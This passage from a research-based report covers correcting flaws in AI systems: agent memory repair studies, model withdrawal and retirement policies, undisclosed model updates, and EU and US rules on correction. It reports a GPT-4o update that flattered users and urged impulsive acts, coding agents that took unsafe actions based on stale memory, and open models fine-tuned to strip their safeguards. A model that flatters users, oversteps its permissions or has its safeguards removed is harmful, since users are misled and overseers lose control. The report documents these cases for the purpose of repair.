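Wang, Yu and colleagues tested the method on 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support, all using GPT-4o. They planted four kinds of error: corrupted facts, outdated facts, facts about another user and inaccurate summaries. After each repair, they checked the new answer. If it was right, they loaded the repaired memory into a fresh agent and asked the last question again. The "right both times" column below combines the two results, and is approximate because they left out repeat answers they could not judge.

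| Repair | Right after repair | Of these, wrong when asked again | Right both times | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the records the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 4.05 |
| Clear the memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 4.03 |
| Let a language model plan the repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 9.80 |
| Rollback | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 5.70 |
| Rollback that replays every step it can | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 24.01 |

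Among the methods that need few model calls, rollback was the best at repairing the failed answer, and it kept every good record. But a repair planned by a language model was more likely to last. Later answers matter as much as the failed one to a developer correcting a flaw, so the planned repair's fuller replay may be worth about four times as many model calls.

Almost none of the benefit came from quarantine. Of the 143 records checked as possible descendants of an error, 141 passed the support check and none were quarantined. The results therefore mainly show the effect of deleting the planted errors and replaying steps. In a second test of 50 cases, most with several corrupted records, rollback repaired 68.0% of the answers, compared with 54.0% for the next best method. Each method was run only once.

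The errors that returned were mostly outdated facts, which came back in 78.1% of the cases that rollback had initially repaired. The researchers had created these errors by restoring an old record and removing the newer one that should have replaced it. Deleting the old record then left the agent with neither, which probably explains many of the later failures.

### Replacing a record instead of deleting it

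*StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured what a coding agent loses when someone deletes a wrong record without replacing it. The agents in the study store facts about a software project. For example, a record may still say that a branch of the code is unprotected after the project's owners have protected it. An agent that trusts the record may overwrite work it isn't allowed to change.

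In October 2026, the team reported results for 150 coding tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol. For each task, they varied only one record.

| State of the record | Tasks handled correctly and safely | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong at first, then repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the incorrect record prevented most unsafe actions but recovered only 6.6 of the 42 percentage points lost in correct results, because the agent still needed the information.

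StateWise checks an action before the agent carries it out. It removes or changes one stored record at a time and has the agent plan again. If the plan changes, the action depends on that record. StateWise then verifies the record by inspecting the project without changing it, or by asking the developer when the question is about their intentions. It saves a correction and records where that correction applies. The agent then makes a new plan, which must pass a separate safety check.

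These extra checks help explain why StateWise did better than an agent with a correct record. The increase from 45.3% with the record removed to 80.7% with a correct one better measures the effect of replacing the record. The developers' replies were simulated, and real developers may answer less reliably.

Asking the agent to verify its notes was much less effective. On another set of 150 cases with wrong records, the team told the agent to inspect the project and refresh relevant information. The agent did so in 105 cases but handled only 42.0% of the 150 correctly, compared with 88.7% for StateWise. Prompting the shop's agent to distrust old notes may therefore not be enough.

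A saved correction also helps with later tasks. In a test of 32 four-task sequences, only the stored records carried over between tasks. Agents using StateWise handled 92.7% of the second, third and fourth tasks correctly, compared with 1.0% when the wrong record remained.

Peng and colleagues also found some evidence from real use in 100 sessions between users and coding agents. They used a language model to identify 60 possible cases in which an agent relied on old information despite contrary evidence, with a visible consequence such as a failed task or a correction by the user. The team kept 40 after checking the cited messages and their order, and calls these candidates, not confirmed failures. Most sessions involved one family of agents. The team studied outdated information and did not test whether a model's flaw persisted after the model was corrected.

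Deleting a wrong record is enough when the agent can find the right information elsewhere, such as the refund rule on the shop's website. But if a record gives the wrong delivery date for Ms Lee's order and no other system holds the date, someone has to ask her for it and save the answer.

### When the wrong record looks like evidence

The shop has to know that a record is wrong before it can replace it or roll it back. Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, studied how errors arise in assistants that remember both text and images. They divide memory into the stages of writing a record, updating it, retrieving it and answering from it. For 467 wrong answers from a system built on a small model, they replaced the output of one stage at a time with a correct one to see whether this fixed the answer.

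Of the 394 failures traced to a stage, 38% occurred in answering, 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating. Roughly 110 failures, those in writing and updating, therefore began with a bad record. In the rest, the record was sound but the assistant failed to find it or use it properly.

The November 2026 study also planted errors in memory and traced them to the answer. As a control, it reordered sentences in the same records without changing any facts. After the planted errors came 267 wrong answers, and restoring only the original fact corrected 209 of them. Another 55 were chance changes or also occurred with the control, and 3 stayed wrong.

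Early errors could persist until the assistant answered, and then look like valid evidence. In one example, a record labels a photograph of a wallflower as frangipani. When the user asks for photographs of frangipani, the assistant returns the wallflower photograph and cites the record. If a check treats the cited record as correct, it will attribute the error to the wrong stage. Planted errors did the most damage when no other record contained the correct fact.

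MemDoctor has the assistant's own model look for errors by working backwards from the answer. The model checks whether the retrieved records contain the necessary facts, then searches the records the assistant did not retrieve, then earlier versions of the records. MemDoctor accepts a diagnosis only if it can find the cited evidence in memory. The search can reveal a label that contradicts a saved photograph, or a fact that disappeared during an update. Jiang and colleagues report that the method improved accuracy on both their test sets.

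MemDoctor can still miss an error that appears in both the records and the answer. It reports no error if the records contain every fact the model identifies as necessary and those facts lead to the answer it gave. The refund agent's error goes unreported because its record and its answer both give "60 days". The shop can find this error only by comparing the record with something outside the memory, such as the refund page.

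If the software saved the model version with each record, the shop can set aside every action and lesson the flawed version produced and keep observations such as order dates. It can check the refund cases against the 30-day rule before letting the agent use them again.

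## Withdrawing a model and telling those who built on it

The shop can clean up its own agent's memory, but not the copies held by its French partner or by strangers who downloaded the partner's model. For those, it can only stop supplying the flawed model and tell people what is wrong with it. How well this works depends mainly on who runs the model.

### Replacing a hosted model and withdrawing a released one

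A provider that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout to ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

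ChatGPT's users didn't have to install anything or even know about the flaw. But OpenAI had to notice it first, and its pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy. The few users who tried the update early seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update properly and had put too little information in its release notes. It promised to describe known limitations when announcing future updates.

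In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM-2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Microsoft had therefore lost control of the model within hours, though the missed test does not show that it was toxic.

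Withdrawing released weights still makes them harder to find, but it achieves less for a popular model that many people have already copied. Casper and colleagues contrast the GPT-4o rollback with OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face. If OpenAI found a flaw in that model, it could publish corrected weights, but each user would have to choose to install them.

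### Pinned versions and customers' fine-tunes

Providers also deliberately leave hosted models unchanged when customers have pinned their software to a dated snapshot or fine-tuned their own version. The provider could switch off a flawed one, but its ordinary retirement policy gives customers time to move to another model.

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, while previews may get only two weeks. It may act faster for safety or legal compliance. Fine-tunes shut down on the same date as their base model. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire its remaining GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 snapshots on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice, apparently half the stated minimum, and OpenAI gives no reason. Some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity and keep using a model after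 its shutdown date.

In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. Partners such as Amazon set their own retirement dates, so a model can remain available through them after Anthropic withdraws it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku until 10 September 2026, although Anthropic had stopped serving it on 20 April. Fine-tunes hosted by a partner can also outlast the original provider's shutdown date. OpenAI will shut down fine-tunes of its August 2024 version of GPT-4o on 14 January 2027, but Microsoft plans to run its customers' fine-tunes of that version until 31 March.

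Owners may lose the ability to retrain a fine-tune while they can still use it. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets out Bedrock's rules for models launched since 7 September 2026. Once Amazon schedules a base model for retirement, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs on it, but they can keep using their existing fine-tunes until the base model's end date, usually six months later. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs altogether on 6 January 2027. An owner who finds a flaw after that can add an instruction prompt or a filter, or move to another model, but can't train the flaw out on OpenAI's platform.

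Retiring a model makes dependence on it obvious. Requests to a retired model fail on Anthropic's and Amazon's services, and Microsoft returns a "410 Gone" error. By contrast, Google Cloud automatically points some Gemini names at the latest stable model, so a customer can receive a correction, or a new flaw, without noticing.

### Changes that providers do not announce

Abraham and Bucknall call a change a *silent update* if it materially affects how a deployed system behaves and the provider does not disclose it. New weights count, and so do changes to the instruction prompt, filter or search system. In August 2026 they reported how nine model developers disclose such changes. They scored each developer on up to 29 questions, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The table gives some of the results.

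| What the developer does | Number of developers |
|---|---|
| Publishes release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 or 4 of 9 |
| Points out safety-related changes | 2 of 9 |
| States which fixed version each moving name currently refers to | 2 of 9 |
| Names the fixed version behind its chatbot | 0 of 7 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the model they call is the one in its safety report | 0 of 9 |

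The second row is uncertain because Abraham and Bucknall give one figure in their text and another in their scores. With either figure, the developers announced new models and prices more reliably than changes to models already in use.

Derived copies are harder to repair when a model's name doesn't identify its release. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases over 19 months. A developer who trained a student model on its answers and recorded only that name as the source would not know which release produced each answer. If DeepSeek later reported a flaw in one release, the developer would have to match the dates of the answers to the release notes, or treat all of them as suspect.

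Abraham and Bucknall also examined seven companies that host other developers' models. Only Together AI stated the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Customers of the other six can't tell whether a corrected model has gone through the kind of 4-bit rounding that can bring back unlearned material. Better disclosure is technically possible, since Replicate, another host, identifies each version by a hash of its contents, which lets customers check that they are still using the version they tested.

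Customers can look for changes by asking a model the same questions every week, but the terms of six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking or contain broader clauses that could discourage it. One person did the study's scoring, although a co-author then checked the evidence. The study measures what developers disclose, so it can't show how often they change a model silently.

### What people gain from holding the weights

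When someone runs downloaded weights on their own computer, the file stays the same until they replace it, so the publisher cannot update it silently. If the publisher's next version is worse, as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o was, the owner can keep the old one. The owner can also test the model without asking permission, compare its weights with another version's, and apply any patches researchers have developed for fine-tunes.

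Researchers benefit for the same reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that when it retires a model, researchers lose access to it for continuing and comparative studies. It has promised to preserve the weights and hopes to make past models available again one day. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Much of what is known about inherited flaws also comes from research on open models, including Conmy's inexpensive replication of Google DeepMind's experiments.

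These benefits depend on holding the weights, so a customer who uses an open model through a hosting company loses some of them. But everyone who holds a copy becomes responsible for correcting it, and the publisher usually has no list of people to notify. People who hold the weights can also remove protections as well as flaws. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

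### Warnings that do not reach the code

How well this works depends partly on whether people act on public warnings. Nguyen and colleagues found that open-source projects still referred to more than a fifth of the publicly flagged models they studied. They also found flagged models in projects that produce 185 software packages and in 1,239 Hugging Face applications that anyone can try in a browser.

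The most widely referenced flagged model, apart from those meant for testing, classifies text as positive or negative. Its file uses the pickle format, which can hide code that runs when the file is loaded. Only four of 24 fine-tunes made from this model had moved to SafeTensors, a safer format that stores only the weights and a description of them. The other 20 do not necessarily contain hostile code, because training software normally writes a new file. Most had not been scanned, though several triggered warnings. Changing the format requires no retraining, so it is much easier than most corrections a flawed model might need.

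Nguyen and colleagues also looked at how developers load flagged models. In 533 places, the code loaded a flagged model in a way that could run hidden code. In 272 of these, the developer used a function with no safeguard, and in the other 261 the developer left out or switched off an available one. None of the common loading patterns the researchers found included a check of where the model came from or whether its file was intact.

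The study mainly concerns software vulnerabilities, not inherited behaviour, and it is incomplete evidence of how people respond to warnings. It did not follow the same projects before and after a warning, so it can't show how many developers stopped using a flagged model. Some who kept using one may never have seen the warning, which appears on the model's page and not in their code. For ordinary software, tools such as pip-audit and Dependabot compare a project's components with a list of known vulnerabilities and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues propose publishing similar machine-readable records for models and showing a warning when a program tries to download a flagged one.

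### What a useful notice contains

A warning about flawed behaviour has to contain more than one about an unsafe file, because the recipient may own a student, a cache or an index instead of the model itself. The shop's notice about its refund error would need four things:

- The affected versions and dates. The shop should give the flawed version's name and a hash of its weights, along with the times when the first server began using it and the last one stopped. A partner can then pick out the answers it saved during that period.
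- A test for the flaw. This should include refund questions in varied wording, the correct answer, and how often the original model got it wrong. If the original failed 1% of the time, a partner that asks ten questions will probably see nothing wrong.
- The kinds of copy affected. The notice should mention students, fine-tunes, quantised copies, stored answers, indexed summaries and agent memories. A partner that only replaces its weights may not think of the other places where "60 days" could remain.
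- The correction and its limits. The shop should supply the corrected weights or say where to get them, and state what it has tested. If it has not tested a 4-bit version, or a model fine-tuned after the correction, it should say so.

For some flaws, publishing the test could be dangerous. For example, a list of prompts that make a model give harmful instructions would help attackers as well as partners. The developer can first send such a test privately to the partners it knows, then publish a general description for everyone else. Owners of undeclared copies would learn that a flaw exists, but would have to devise their own test.

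Developers also need a rule for when to send a notice. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers:

- A large change in a model's abilities or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a new safety evaluation.
- A smaller but measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation.
- Any change to the surrounding system, such as its instruction prompt or filters, would require an entry in a public log within a fixed time.

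They present their numerical thresholds only as examples, and acknowledge that developers might tune their models to the tests used to measure a change.

These triggers could miss a narrow correction. If the shop trains its model to answer "30 days" and changes nothing else, the model's overall abilities stay the same and its answers barely change on average. The list of system changes also doesn't include changes to the weights. A rule for corrections would therefore need another trigger. A developer that knowingly fixes a flaw should announce the fix, however little the model changes overall.

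### Duties to correct and notify under the EU AI Act

Article 20 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) creates a duty to correct and notify, but only for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications. It binds the *provider*, the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system, as appropriate. It must also inform distributors and, where applicable, importers and the organisations that use the system. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must investigate the cause and tell the authorities.

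Under the Act, withdrawing a system means stopping further supply, while recalling it means getting it back from the organisations that have it or stopping its use there. Microsoft's deletion of WizardLM-2 was a withdrawal in this sense, because it did not affect the copies people already had.

Article 20 does not apply yet. An amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives these dates.

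The duty under Article 20 covers the whole system, so new weights alone would probably not satisfy it if a recruitment tool's cache or index keeps returning a discriminatory assessment. This duty does not require the provider to inform a firm that secretly trained its own model on the tool's answers, because that firm is neither a distributor nor a known user. If the firm sells that model as a recruitment tool, it becomes a provider itself and must correct a flaw once it has reason to suspect one. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system also becomes its provider, and the original provider must generally give it the information it needs.

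Other rules cover general-purpose models, which developers can build into many different products. Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required providers of these models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on them, although many open-source models are exempt. A serious flaw could belong in that documentation, but the article does not require a separate warning about each correction. Under Article 55, providers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the authorities, but need not tell everyone who holds a copy. The European Commission can also ask a provider to withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

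The shop's assistant answers questions about refunds, which is not a high-risk use. Article 20 would therefore not require the shop to tell anyone about its mistake, although its contracts or consumer law might.

### US orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered some companies to delete models as well as data. These orders bind only the companies in the cases they settle, so they do not create a general duty to correct flawed models. They are based on how a company obtained or used its data, and can apply even if the resulting model works perfectly.

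In 2021 the FTC settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled customers about its use of face recognition and had kept photos after people closed their accounts. The order required the company to delete those photos, any face-recognition models or algorithms developed with its users' photos, and the face embeddings of users who had not given their consent. Such an order can therefore cover embeddings stored in a search index as well as a model's weights.

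What an order covers depends on its wording. The FTC's 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, which had harvested data from Facebook users, covered any information or work product that originated even partly from that data. Such wording could include cached answers and written summaries, which are neither models nor algorithms. The 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid required it to delete images collected for its face-recognition system and anything developed from them. It went further than the Cambridge Analytica order by also requiring Rite Aid to tell third parties that had received this material to delete it.

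None of these orders mentions distillation. A student model trained only on another model's answers has never processed the original photos, but the FTC could argue that its developer used them indirectly. If the company named in the order made the student model, that argument would depend on the meaning of phrases such as "developed with". If an unrelated firm made it, the FTC would probably need a separate case against that firm.
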